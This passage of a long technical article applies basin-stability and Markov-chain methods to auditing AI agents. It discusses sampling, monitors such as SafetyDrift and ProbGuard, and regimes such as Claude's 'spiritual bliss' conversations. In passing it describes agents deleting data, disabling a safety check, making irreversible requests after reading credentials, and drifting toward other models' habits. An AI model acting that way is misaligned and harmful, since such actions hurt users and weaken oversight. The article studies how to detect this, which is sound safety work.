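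Local stability and basin stability can rank systems in opposite orders. Menck and colleagues studied networks of 100 coupled oscillators that should all keep the same rhythm. As the wiring became more random, the networks got better at this by the usual local measure, but their basin stability fell exponentially.

### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody has to know the shape of the basin to estimate its size. The procedure that Schultz and colleagues describe has four steps:

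1. Draw N starting states independently from the reference distribution.
2. Run the system from each one until it is clear where it settles.
3. Count the number M of runs that settled in A.
4. Estimate S(A) as M/N.

Each run either ends in A or doesn't, like a toss of a biased coin, so the standard error of the estimate is √(S(1 − S)/N). If 100 of 400 runs end with a permanent backlog, the estimate is 0.25 and the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/400), or about 0.022. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.29. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

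The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula. Four hundred runs give the same precision for a system with three variables as for one with three million, which makes sampling attractive for AI agents. However, each run may take longer to settle in a larger system, and the auditor has to recognize where it settled. (In some systems the basins interleave so finely that rounding errors decide the result.)

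The relative error is larger for small basins. For S = 0.01 and 500 runs, the standard error is about 0.0045, nearly half of S. Reducing it to a tenth of S would take about 9,900 runs. Menck and colleagues used 500 runs per estimate, which keeps the standard error below a tenth of S only when S is above 1/6.

Sampling may miss a small basin entirely. If an attractor has basin stability b, one run misses it with probability 1 − b, and N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − b)^N. In *Modularity of biological systems*, Kadelka, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) searched for attractors in random networks of 60 variables, using 500 random starts for each network. They state that this finds an attractor whose basin contains 0.6% of the states 95% of the time, which matches the formula, since 0.994^500 is about 0.049. An attractor whose basin contains 0.9% of the states would be missed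 about 1% of the time.

In the yeast model, where the full list is available as a check, a sample of 500 random starts would miss any given seven-state basin about 18% of the time and the one-state basin 78% of the time.

Kadelka and colleagues weren't worried about missing attractors with small basins, because biologically meaningful attractors tend to have large ones. An auditor can't assume the same about harmful attractors. Long runs of an agent are also expensive, so N may be closer to 50 than to 500. With 50 runs, the chance of missing a regime that occurs 1% of the time is about 60%. Even a regime that occurs 5% of the time would be missed in about one audit out of thirteen. As a rule of thumb, if a regime doesn't appear in N runs, its probability is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 50 runs that limit is 6%, which is high for a regime that involves deleting customers' data.

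### Small pushes

An attractor with a large basin can still be sensitive to small disturbances. For Boolean networks, the standard measure of resistance to such disturbances is *coherence*. A state's coherence is the fraction of its single-variable flips that leave it in the same basin, and a basin's coherence is the average over its states.

In the agent with synchronous updating, flipping B or W always moves the agent to a different basin, and flipping U never does. All three basins therefore have a coherence of 1/3. The cycle's basin is twice as large as each of the others but no harder to leave.

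Bavisetty and colleagues proved in 2025 that in a network of N variables, a basin of |B| states has a coherence of at most about log₂|B|/N, plus a correction that shrinks as N grows. For example, suppose a basin in a network of 100 variables consists of all the states in which three particular variables have fixed values. The basin holds 2^97 states, an eighth of the total. Only flips of those three variables lead out of it, so its coherence is 97%, exactly log₂|B|/N.

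If the same number of states were scattered at random, only about an eighth of flips would land in the basin, giving a coherence of about 12.5%. So two basins of the same size can respond very differently to small errors. A basin of the first kind would do very well in tests that corrupt one memory entry at a time, but the system would still end up outside it seven times out of eight if its whole state were randomized.

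Basin coherence is an average over the whole basin, but an undisturbed system sits at the attractor. Bavisetty, Wheeler and Kadelka (2025), in *Attractors are less stable than their basins*, measured the coherence of basins and attractors separately. They give two three-variable networks with the same basin sizes, 5 and 3, and the same basin coherences, 2/3 and 4/9. Both attractors have a coherence of 1/3 in one network, while the attractors in the other have coherences of 1 and 2/3. Across 122 published biological models, they found that attractors were consistently less stable than the states leading to them.

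In the yeast table, three of the other attractors differ from G1 in a single variable. Switching MBF on, or switching either Cdh1 or Sic1 off, puts the model into one of them, where it stays. At least 3 of the 11 possible flips move the model out of G1, so the coherence of the G1 state itself is at most 73%, even though its basin contains 86% of the states. *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks* (2009) also describes G1 as more sensitive to disturbance than the model's other states. Auditors therefore have reason to disturb agents after they have settled, as well as sampling random starts.

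### Speed of return and harm on the way

Basin stability depends only on where a run ends. An agent that recovers from a false note within an hour has the same basin stability as one that takes three weeks, if both recover equally often. In *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016) generalized the measure to also account for the path back. They applied it to a model of the Earth's carbon cycle, making the stability of the normal state depend on the return time.

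A system can also do damage during a run and then recover. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *A checkpoints capturing timing-robust Boolean model of the budding yeast cell cycle*, examined a later version of the yeast model that keeps G1 as its resting state even when the timing of the updates varies. Their software checked every possible order of updates. In some orders, the cell began to divide before it had finished copying its DNA. The original model by Li and colleagues has the same fault when its variables don't all update at the same time. A basin count would record such a run as a success if it ended in G1. It would also record a success for an agent that wiped a database and later returned to normal operation.

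*Survivability* measures this second kind of failure. It is the fraction of disturbed runs that stay inside an acceptable region throughout a stated period. Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022), in *Ambient Forcing*, computed survivability and basin stability for models of power grids and found that survivability was generally lower. On a standard test grid with realistic disturbances, the lowest basin stability of any component was 0.983 and the lowest survivability was 0.95. Auditors could compute both measures from the same runs if they log each run throughout.

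### Sampling only states that can occur

The sampling procedure assumes that every draw from the reference distribution is a possible state of the system. But in a power grid, most combinations of voltages and currents would break the laws of electric circuits. Büttner and colleagues developed ambient forcing to deal with this. The method starts from the normal operating state and pushes the variables of one component in a random direction. At every instant, it removes the part of the push that would violate a constraint. The push stops after a random length of time, leaving the grid in a disturbed state that satisfies all the constraints.

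Suppose two quantities must always add up to 1, and a push would raise the first by 0.2. The part of the push that respects the constraint raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, so a disturbance aimed at one variable spreads to another. Büttner and colleagues found that disturbances in their grids spread to neighboring components whenever a constraint was involved. They consider this realistic because a real fault would also spread.

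The same problem arises when an auditor edits an agent's memory by hand. For example, the harness might always write a log entry when it marks a task as finished, while the auditor adds only the mark. If the agent then behaves strangely, the auditor has learned only about a state that no deployment would produce. An agent has no equations to project onto, but the auditor can get a similar result by causing the disturbance in a way that could happen in deployment. To plant the false note, the auditor can take the tool offline for a minute and let the agent write the note itself. If the agent also switches to the workaround during the outage, the test includes that too.

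A state can be valid without being sensible. The note in the example is false, and an audit limited to accurate memories would exclude the disturbance that causes the problem.

### Using records instead of experiments

*Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data* (van Kan, Jegminat and Donges, 2021) describes how to estimate basin stability from a long record of a system's behavior, without a model of the system. This helps when nobody can run the system from chosen starting points. The method locates the attractors in the data, cuts the record at each sudden jump that marks a disturbance, and checks which attractor, if any, the system settled on in each segment. The estimated basin stability of an attractor A is the number of segments that settled on A divided by the number that settled on any attractor.

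Estimating basin stability from a record of the system's behavior requires the record to be much longer than the typical gap between disturbances, and that gap to be much longer than the time the system needs to settle. The disturbances must be strong enough to push the system into other basins. If they are all mild, the system will return every time and the estimate will be too high.

Tests of the method used simulated records, for which the true answer could be computed. About 100 disturbances were enough in a one-variable rainforest model, while a five-variable model of Atlantic Ocean circulation needed about 1,000. Errors were largest near tipping points, where people most want to know a system's stability, because the system recovers so slowly there that the next disturbance often arrives first. Dropping the segments that are interrupted this way can also bias the result, since it undercounts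 any attractor that takes longer to reach.

Suppose a customer-service agent has a serious disturbance about once a week and settles within half a day. The gap between disturbances is 14 times the settling time, which is probably adequate. But 100 disturbances would take nearly two years, and the operator will have changed the model or the harness several times by then. van Kan and colleagues handle such slow changes by splitting the record into periods in which the system stays roughly the same. Here, that would leave only a dozen or so disturbances for each version of the agent. A company that runs 100 separate copies could collect 100 disturbances in a week.

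Agents pose a further difficulty because a disturbance usually leaves most of their memory in place. In these simulations, each disturbance moved the system to a new state that did not depend on its previous one. Suppose that the invented agent, updating at random, is in 000 when an outage plants the false note. It has an even chance of ending in 111. If it recovers from the first two outages and gets stuck in 111 after the third, further outages will leave it there. After 100 outages, 98 will have ended in 111, giving an estimate of 0.98 instead of 0.5. The auditor can avoid this error by counting only the disturbances that struck while the agent was working normally, but this copy of the agent then provides only three observations.

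## Turning a running agent into a model with states

The full state of a deployed agent has five parts: its context window, its stored memory, the files and accounts it can change, the other agents and users it deals with, and the settings of its harness, which some papers call the scaffold. If a model omits any of these, two copies of the agent can look identical in the model and then behave differently. For example, two copies of a customer-service agent may each have just told a customer that a refund is on its way, when only one has issued it. A model that omits the payment account could treat both copies as being in the same state.

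| Omitted from the model | How the two copies might differ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The harness has trimmed an old instruction from one copy's context | Only the other copy still follows the instruction |
| Stored memory | One copy has a note that the refund tool is broken | That copy sends the next refund to a human |
| Files and accounts | In one case the order already has a refund | One customer gets paid twice |
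| Other agents and users | A second agent is working on one of the tickets | The two agents undo each other's changes |
| Harness settings | One harness retries failed calls and the other doesn't | After a timeout, only one copy issues the refund |

A setting that never changes can be part of the update rule, but one that an operator might change during deployment, such as how much effort the model puts into each step, has to be in the state.

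*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyzed 143,209 runs of coding agents and found that the choice of model, scaffold and effort level systematically shifted what the agents did. Even set-ups with nearly equal success rates could work in reproducibly different ways. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that earlier studies can't separate the effects of scaffold and model, because they compared agents that differed in both.

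Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, compared four language models on a customer-service benchmark, tau2-bench. They used each model's logs to map which action can follow which, and these separate maps had 80–92% of their transitions in common. A single map built from all four models' logs fitted every model perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of a shared structure because each model's runs helped to build the map. The researchers conclude that the harness shapes this structure more than the model does. But two models can share every transition and still differ in how often they take each one, which would change the sizes of the basins.

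### Groupings that work and groupings that don't

Nobody can list all the states of such an agent, so an auditor has to group them under a few labels, a step called *coarse-graining*. A grouping preserves the system's behavior if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups.

The invented agent from the earlier sections has such a grouping when it updates one randomly chosen variable at a time. The agent is "normal" if B (the false note) and W (the workaround) are both off, "stuck" if both are on, and "undecided" if they differ. From each of the four undecided states, it becomes normal, becomes stuck, or stays undecided, each with probability 1/3. Three labels can therefore replace the eight states without changing any prediction about whether the agent gets stuck.

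Grouping states by U, the backlog, produces a coarse model that loses the harmful attractor. Suppose an auditor starts 100 runs with a backlog, 50 in state 001 and 50 in state 111. From 001 the backlog clears with probability 1/3 at each step, and from 111 it never clears. About 17 backlogs clear on the first step, so the auditor estimates the probability of clearing as 1/6 per step. At that rate, only about 3 of the 100 backlogs would remain after 20 steps, but the 50 that started in 111 remain forever.

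The omitted variables also make the system appear to have a longer memory. The older a backlog is, the more likely the agent is in state 111. A new backlog has a 17% chance of clearing at the next step, but one that has lasted five steps has only about a 4% chance. The label "backlog" covers both cases, so the auditor would also need to know the history.

### Three ways to label the steps

An auditor can use text embeddings to define an agent's states. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the auditor treats each cluster of similar texts as a state. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) tried this on a small language model that rewrote its previous sentence at each of 50 steps. When the prompt asked for a more fluent sentence with the same meaning, the output soon settled.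 When the prompt asked the model to summarize the sentence and negate its main idea, no clusters appeared.

The number of states in the settled run depended on how wide a cluster could be. A radius of 0.1 gave five clusters, 0.2 gave two, and 0.3 gave one. Five was probably too many, because the similarities between those clusters were all above 0.78, on a scale where 0.65 already indicates a close match. Each cluster covered an unbroken stretch of time. If an agent left a cluster and later came back, the auditor would have to recognize the two stretches as the same state before counting any transitions.

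This method needs only text, but it loses whatever the text leaves out. For example, an agent can write the same cheerful status report after a successful repair or after a database has been deleted. The embedding may also place "the tool works" close to "the tool no longer works", even though they mean opposite things. Tacheny doesn't claim that the embedding space is the system's true state space.

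**Tool use and errors.** Agents that use tools leave more concrete records. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses fixed rules to give each step of a coding agent's log one of 13 labels. Clean edits, edits that cause syntax errors, passed tests and failed tests get separate labels. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) uses only four labels (explore, execute, plan and verify) for 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. Four "verify" steps in a row, with no edit between them, never occurred in a successful run, so this pattern is a plausible sign of a stuck agent. The "plan" label never occurred because SWE-agent requires a tool command on every turn. The scheme therefore misses any planning the model does alongside a command.

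Cho and colleagues use the agent's last action as its state, which gives between 7 and 43 states for each of 12 public datasets. The last action helps predict the next one, but it is far from a complete state. Across five datasets, the average uncertainty about the next action was 2.44 bits for a model that used only how common each action was, 0.93 bits for a model that also used the last action, and 0.73 bits for the best model with a longer history. For SWE-agent, the longer history reduced the uncertainty by over a third, from 1.07 bits to 0.69.

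Tool labels leave out most of the content of an action, so an edit that fixes a bug and an edit that disables a safety check would get the same label if both ran without an error.

**Hand-written safety levels.** *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels), and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). Twelve rules reduce the 60 combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that has read login credentials is at least at the elevated level. If it then makes an irreversible network request, it moves to violated.

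These labels relate directly to harm, and they keep some history because the data and tool levels never go down. But the classifier uses the type of tool and the sensitivity of the files, not the content the agent sends, so if the agent reads customer records and then emails a properly anonymized summary, the email can still count as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate their violation rates. An auditor who writes the rules in advance will also miss any harm that no rule describes.

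### Fitting a Markov chain to logs

Once every step has a label, the auditor can estimate the probability of each transition. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a pipeline for this, TraceToChain. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the step is a retry. It then merges similar steps into clusters and chooses the number of clusters that separates them best. Each cluster is a state, and there are two extra absorbing states, success and failure. (An *absorbing state* is one that the system never leaves.)

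The next step is to count. If c_ij is the number of times that state j followed state i, c_i is the total number of transitions out of i, and m is the number of clusters, then the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2)

The added 1 is *smoothing*, which stops a transition from getting probability zero just because it is missing from a small log. Suppose there are five clusters and the logs contain 20 transitions out of "retry", 12 of them to "tool call" and none to failure. The estimated probabilities are 13/27, or 48%, for a tool call and 1/27, or about 4%, for failure.

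This smoothing is a problem for an auditor looking for lasting patterns. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 transitions out of "workaround", all leading straight back to it. The formula still gives each of the six other outcomes a probability of 1/1,007, so the fitted chain leaves "workaround" after about 168 steps on average. The formula also gives every state a small chance of moving directly to success or failure, so under the model, every run must eventually end in one of the two. They are therefore the only attractors the fitted chain can have, however long the real agent would stay stuck.

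TraceToChain next tests whether earlier history helps predict the next state. A *first-order* chain predicts the next state from the current one alone, and a *second-order* chain also uses the previous state. With five clusters, a second-order chain needs 25 rows of probabilities instead of five, so it will nearly always fit the logs at least slightly better. The pipeline therefore compares the chains using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against a penalty for each extra parameter. If the second-order chain still scores better, the pipeline rejects the first-order one.

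A separate test compares how long successful runs take in the logs and in the fitted chain. This test is weak by itself. On 15 sets of simulated logs from a second-order process, it rejected none of the fitted first-order chains, while the Akaike test rejected all of them. TraceToChain accepts only chains that pass both tests. It accepted all 30 chains that it fitted to logs from a first-order process.

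In a first-order chain, the one-step probabilities determine the two-step probabilities, so an auditor can also check the model by multiplying the fitted matrix by itself and comparing the result with the two-step transitions in the logs. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check to language models, which it divides into hidden regimes, and finds that most runs of reasoning models fit a first-order chain reasonably well.

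However, a model that passes a short-range check can still be wrong about the long run. In the backlog example, the fitted chain predicts that 69% of backlogs will remain after two steps, and the true figure is 72%. With only 100 runs, sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the auditor wouldn't notice the difference. After 20 steps, the chain predicts that 3% will remain, when 50% actually do.

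Finally, the auditor should test the chain on runs that weren't used to fit it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* did this for seven simulated agent frameworks, using 200 runs for fitting and another 200 for testing in each. The predicted probability of success by each step differed from the observed share of runs that had succeeded by then by at most 0.053. The success-time test showed no significant difference in any framework (lowest p-value 0.776).

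These results are good, but the simulated runs came from an absorbing Markov chain with some noise added. The results therefore show that the pipeline can recover such a chain when one exists, but not that deployed agents behave like one. The paper leaves raw runs from the benchmarks SWE-bench (software repair) and tau-bench (customer service) for later work, because they need stable definitions of the features for each step.

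### SafetyDrift and the certainty of violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted their chain to 285 of the 357 traces they collected from Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated workplace. A first-order model predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, a second-order model 81.6%, and a third-order model 83.6%. A statistical test rejected the first-order assumption, but they kept the first-order model because it was simpler and faster. The first-order and second-order versions of their monitor both detected 94.7% of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%.

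The 75.3% accuracy is the share of steps on which the level stays the same. In the fitted matrix, the most likely next level is always the current one, so a model that picks the most likely outcome always predicts no change. An auditor cares more about the steps on which the level does change.

Their most striking result is that the probability of an eventual violation is 1 from every state. As the abstract says, this is a consequence of the design. Risk levels never fall, the violated state is absorbing, every other level has some path to it, and there is no state for a finished task. Any chain with this structure gives a probability of 1, even if the chance of a violation is one in a million per step, because the modeled agent has unlimited time and no other state to end in.

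Adding a state for finishing the task changes the probability that an agent ever commits a violation. In the fitted chain, an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step. If it also had a 14% chance of finishing its task and stopping, the probability that it ever commits a violation would be 7/(7 + 14), or one third. In the data, 171 of the 357 traces contained no violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori caution that agents normally finish and stop, and that the relevant figure is the probability over a limited number of steps.

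| Task type | Traces | Traces with a violation | Probability of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67%, depending on the level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% from any level |

Even these figures assume that the run lasts five more steps, but the differences between task types are too large to ignore. They also explain why the pooled model, which left task type out of the state, gives a higher chance of a violation within five steps from the mild level (46.3%) than from the critical level (29.5%). Mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, which are dangerous at every level, while critical states came from all four types. Within each task type, higher levels were more dangerous,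 as expected.

### Attractors and basins in a fitted chain

A *recurrent class* of a Markov chain is a set of states that all lead to one another and that the chain never leaves. It is the random counterpart of an attractor. The rest of the vocabulary carries over too:

| Boolean network | Markov chain |
|---|---|
| Attractor | Recurrent class |
| Single-state attractor | Absorbing state |
| Weak basin | States with a positive probability of reaching the class |
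| Strong basin | States that reach the class with probability 1 |
| Basin stability | Probability of reaching the class, averaged over the reference distribution |

The formula (I − Q)⁻¹L from the previous section gives the probability of reaching each class. In the three-label version of the invented agent, "normal" and "stuck" are absorbing, and an undecided agent reaches each with probability 1/2, as it did in the full model.

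A set of states is a recurrent class only if the probability of leaving it is exactly zero, which is impossible to establish from logs. If an agent spends 1,000 steps in a pattern and never leaves, the probability of leaving could still be as high as about 0.3% per step. The pattern is permanent in a chain fitted without smoothing, but temporary in one fitted with TraceToChain's smoothing. It seems more sensible to estimate how long the pattern lasts and compare that with the length of the deployment. For example, a pattern that typically lasts a year is effectively permanent in a two-month deployment.

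*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain of this kind to warn of trouble while an agent is running. Each state is a combination of yes-or-no facts. For a simulated household robot, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard counts transitions in past runs and smooths the counts only for transitions that a human expert has marked as possible. This is better than smoothing every transition, because a state that really is permanent can stay permanent in the model.

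ProbGuard then uses a program called PRISM for *probabilistic model checking*. PRISM takes the chain and a precisely written requirement, such as "the system never reaches an unsafe state", and computes the probability that the requirement holds from each state. In this example, PRISM computes the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state and subtracts it from 1 to get the probability that the requirement holds. If this probability falls below a threshold for the robot's current state, ProbGuard stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt.

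Without ProbGuard, 40.6% of runs in the household tests were unsafe, and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. With warnings instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. The chain therefore helped prevent unsafe runs, although these results don't show that its probabilities were accurate.

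Model checking can also handle some requirements that depend on the past. ProbGuard's tests on a self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model, include rules such as "stop within 10 seconds of a yellow light". The current traffic situation doesn't show how much of the 10 seconds is left, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the state. An auditor could similarly add the age of a backlog or the number of recent failures to an AI agent's state. But each addition multiplies the number of states, and the auditor has to know which part of the history matters.

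The calculation is exact for the fitted chain, but the chain is an estimate. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 traces per task. They calculate that guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household tasks. That guarantee covers only sampling error, so if the yes-or-no facts omit something important, as the backlog label does, more traces won't fix the problem.

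The self-driving tests also showed that the estimates are much more fragile when a system rarely changes state. The car stayed in the same state on more than 99.9% of steps, and with smoothing, the strongest guarantee required an impractically large number of traces. When a system leaves a state only once in many thousands of steps, small errors in the estimated exit probabilities can greatly change the prediction of where it ends up. This is a problem for auditors because the attractors they look for are states that a system rarely leaves.

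### From genes to agents

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect gene regulation with AI agents. It compares a gene to a single agent capability, the protein the gene produces to a message or tool call, and the molecules that regulate the gene to observations and prompts. Chemical marks that change a gene's behavior without changing its DNA correspond to the agent's chat history and stored documents, which change the agent's behavior without changing the model's weights.

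Banu proves that a gene and an agent capability have the same mathematical form. Each has an internal state, produces an output that depends on that state, and moves to a new state when it receives an input. Banu explicitly does not claim that they share mechanisms, timing or patterns of failure, and the form is general enough to include a vending machine. The proof justifies describing an agent as a system with states and an update rule, which basin analysis requires, but it doesn't identify the states or the rule.

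One of Banu's theorems concerns long-run behavior. If every step uses at least a fixed amount of a budget that never refills, the agent must eventually stop. For example, an agent with 10,000 tokens that uses at least 50 per step can take at most 200 steps. As in SafetyDrift, the conclusion follows from the structure of the model. The theorem doesn't apply if the operator renews the budget, say, every morning.

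Banu tests parts of the framework, mostly on synthetic data. A repair method inspired by protein folding recovered 56.2% of deliberately corrupted data records, compared with 5.5% for a strict reader. Retrying with the error message succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for retrying without it. An "immune system" detected every simulated agent whose behavior had shifted, with false alarms in 0.4% of cases. These tests check that the software handles artificial faults as designed, but they don't test for attractors or measure basins.

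Banu also reports several negative results. A simple check for repeated text detected exact loops better than the more elaborate measure the paper proposes, and evolutionary search for better agent configurations did not beat random changes. Two agents with identical interfaces in Banu's sense can have completely different attractors, because the interface doesn't determine which state follows which. The biological patterns may therefore be more useful to people who build agents than to auditors.

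## Settled regimes observed in running AI systems

Researchers have run language models in several kinds of closed loop and seen them settle into regimes. Measuring basins as well requires keeping the update rule fixed, varying the starting state, and counting how often each regime follows. Conversations between two copies of the same model come closest to meeting these requirements.

### Two copies of one model

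Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were told little more than that they were free to do what they liked. In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it emerged without intentional training.

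Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times on average. The endings varied more. The most common emoji appeared in 65.5% of the conversations, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

In the card's automated alignment tests, Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended in Buddhist-sounding verse. The 90–100% figure measures something different because it is for an early topic of conversation, not for reaching the final state.

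The bliss state seems to be much rarer with human users. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing and flagged 1,787 for signs of extreme happiness in the model. About 69 of those (3.87%) were grouped as recursive, philosophical exploration of consciousness, or one in 3,600 of all conversations screened. This count doesn't measure the bliss state itself, and many of the conversations were probably short. Still, a regime that dominates under one reference distribution can apparently be very rare under another.

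The bliss state also depended on the copies being unable to end the conversation. When Anthropic let them end it, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase. Allowing an exit changes the update rule by adding the "finished" state that the SafetyDrift chain lacked.

Nobody has shown that spiritual bliss is an attractor in the strict sense. If a conversation keeps its full text, the context grows with every turn, so the system never returns to an earlier state. Only a coarse description of the conversation, such as "exchanging emoji", can stay the same, and 30 turns are too few to show for how long.

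The transient can last 50 turns or more. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes conversations in which the user repeatedly sent only "hi". For about seven turns, the model responded with confusion and commented on the repetition. It then told stories or wrote newsletters, which became more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or "hi"s. An auditor who stopped at turn 30 would have recorded storytelling as the settled regime.

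*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives results for seven models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with itself, which began with differently worded instructions to act freely. A dash means the summary gives no figure.

| Model | Most common topic | Reported end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, about 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness, about 35% | – |
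| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, about 50% | Single emoji, about 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether its words are a performance, about 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, about 50% | Circular talk about being unable to stop, 55% |

The 35% for Opus 4 looks inconsistent with the earlier 90–100%. The later analysis probably assigned each conversation one main topic and counted introspection and uncertainty separately, while the earlier figure grouped consciousness, self-awareness and the nature of existence together.

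For each model, these results are close to a basin measurement, because the update rule is fixed, the opening varies, and the share of runs reaching each end state is recorded. For Opus 4.1, the probability of ending in spiritual bliss is 32%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26–38%. An end state that never appeared in 200 runs probably occurs less than 1.5% of the time. But these probabilities apply only to a few wordings of "do what you like". A deployed agent starts with a task, tools and stored memories, so its shares could be completely different.

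They also go out of date quickly. According to the summary, spiritual bliss disappeared starting with the 4.5 models, so an auditor can't assume that a new version has the same regimes as the last one.

### Debates between different models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) credit the blogger Scott Alexander with a possible explanation for the bliss state. Each copy of the model may slightly amplify the other's positive tendencies, and this adds up over many turns. Their own experiments examine whether other models also have characteristic regimes and what happens when two different models talk.

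Two models took opposite sides on one of 20 controversial topics and debated for 20 turns. The two sides were the same model in *self-play* and different models in *mixed play*. The abstract gives the number of models as seven, but the methods section lists ten, including Claude Opus 4.5, which was run only in 10-turn self-play debates because of the cost.

Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers, subtracted the average embedding for that topic, and compared the final replies. The self-play debates started in much the same region and moved apart, and each model's debates ended in a separate region. This also happened when neither side had an assigned position. Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and these ended in similar regions again.

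According to the conference abstract of *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, these regimes depend more on the model than on the topic. The method partly produces this result, because it subtracts each topic's average, which removes much of the topic's effect before the comparison. The results do show that the models differ from one another in similar ways across topics.

The paper's separation score is also weaker evidence than it seems. For a model A, the score is the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of A's endpoints around their center. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared gap between their centers. The score is therefore above 1 even when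 the centers coincide, and two equally spread sets that overlapped completely would score 2. The eight reported scores range from 1.50 to 4.08, and four are below 2. The plots of diverging debates and the repeated runs are better evidence that the regimes belong to the models.

In mixed play, the question is how far each model moves toward its partner's usual endpoint. If s_A and s_B are the self-play endpoints of models A and B on a topic, and m is where A ends up when it debates B, the pull on A is

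α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

An α of 0 means A has not moved toward B's endpoint, and an α of 1 means it has moved the whole way in that direction. Averaged over partners, α was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model, and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily moved. α often differed greatly between the two models in a pair. When Haiku debated Nvidia's Nemotron, for example, α was 0.54 higher for Nemotron than for Haiku.

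Over the 17 pairings, the two models ended an average of 23.6% closer together than in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly farther apart.

Part of the measured pull may be due to chance. If a self-play debate happens to end unusually far from the partner's endpoint, another debate will probably end closer to it, whatever the partner does. The models also moved sideways from the line between the two endpoints, by 0.73 to 0.89 of its length. Some of that movement is probably also due to chance, but it suggests that the two self-play regimes poorly predict where a mixed pair will end up.

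The replies provide separate evidence of influence. A judge model scored them for eight traits from 0 to 1. In self-play, Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model (0.33, against 0.12 for Qwen 3.5), and its partners did so more when they debated Haiku. GPT models that were told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it over the debate, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

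An agent can pass a test when run alone and then pick up different habits from another company's agent, which is a concern for auditors. However, the study does not divide a model's starting states into basins. In self-play, each model's debates ended in one broad region. If that is the model's only regime, its basin contains every starting state, and measuring the basin's size would add no information.

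### One model rewriting its own text

The prompt can also determine the regime. Tacheny's two rewriting loops from the previous section used the same 8-billion-parameter model and started from the same sentence about music. In the fluent loop, each sentence had a similarity of 0.82–0.95 to the one before, and similarity to the original leveled off at about 0.75. In the negation loop, similarity between consecutive sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Changing the prompt changed the update rule, so the two loops are different systems.

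Tacheny uses "attractor" for the center of any sufficiently long stretch of similar outputs. At the middle cluster-width setting, the fluent loop had two attractors, at steps 0–18 and 21–50. The run left the first attractor, which makes that attractor part of the transient under the stricter definition. The second may be too, and Tacheny makes no claim about what happens after step 50. Each prompt was run only once, from a single starting sentence, so the experiment provides no evidence about basins.

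Neither loop cycled among several clusters, a pattern for which the framework has a category. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which repeated paraphrasing ended up alternating between two texts. This is much closer to how the invented agent with the false note flip-flopped.

### One set of rules with two outcomes

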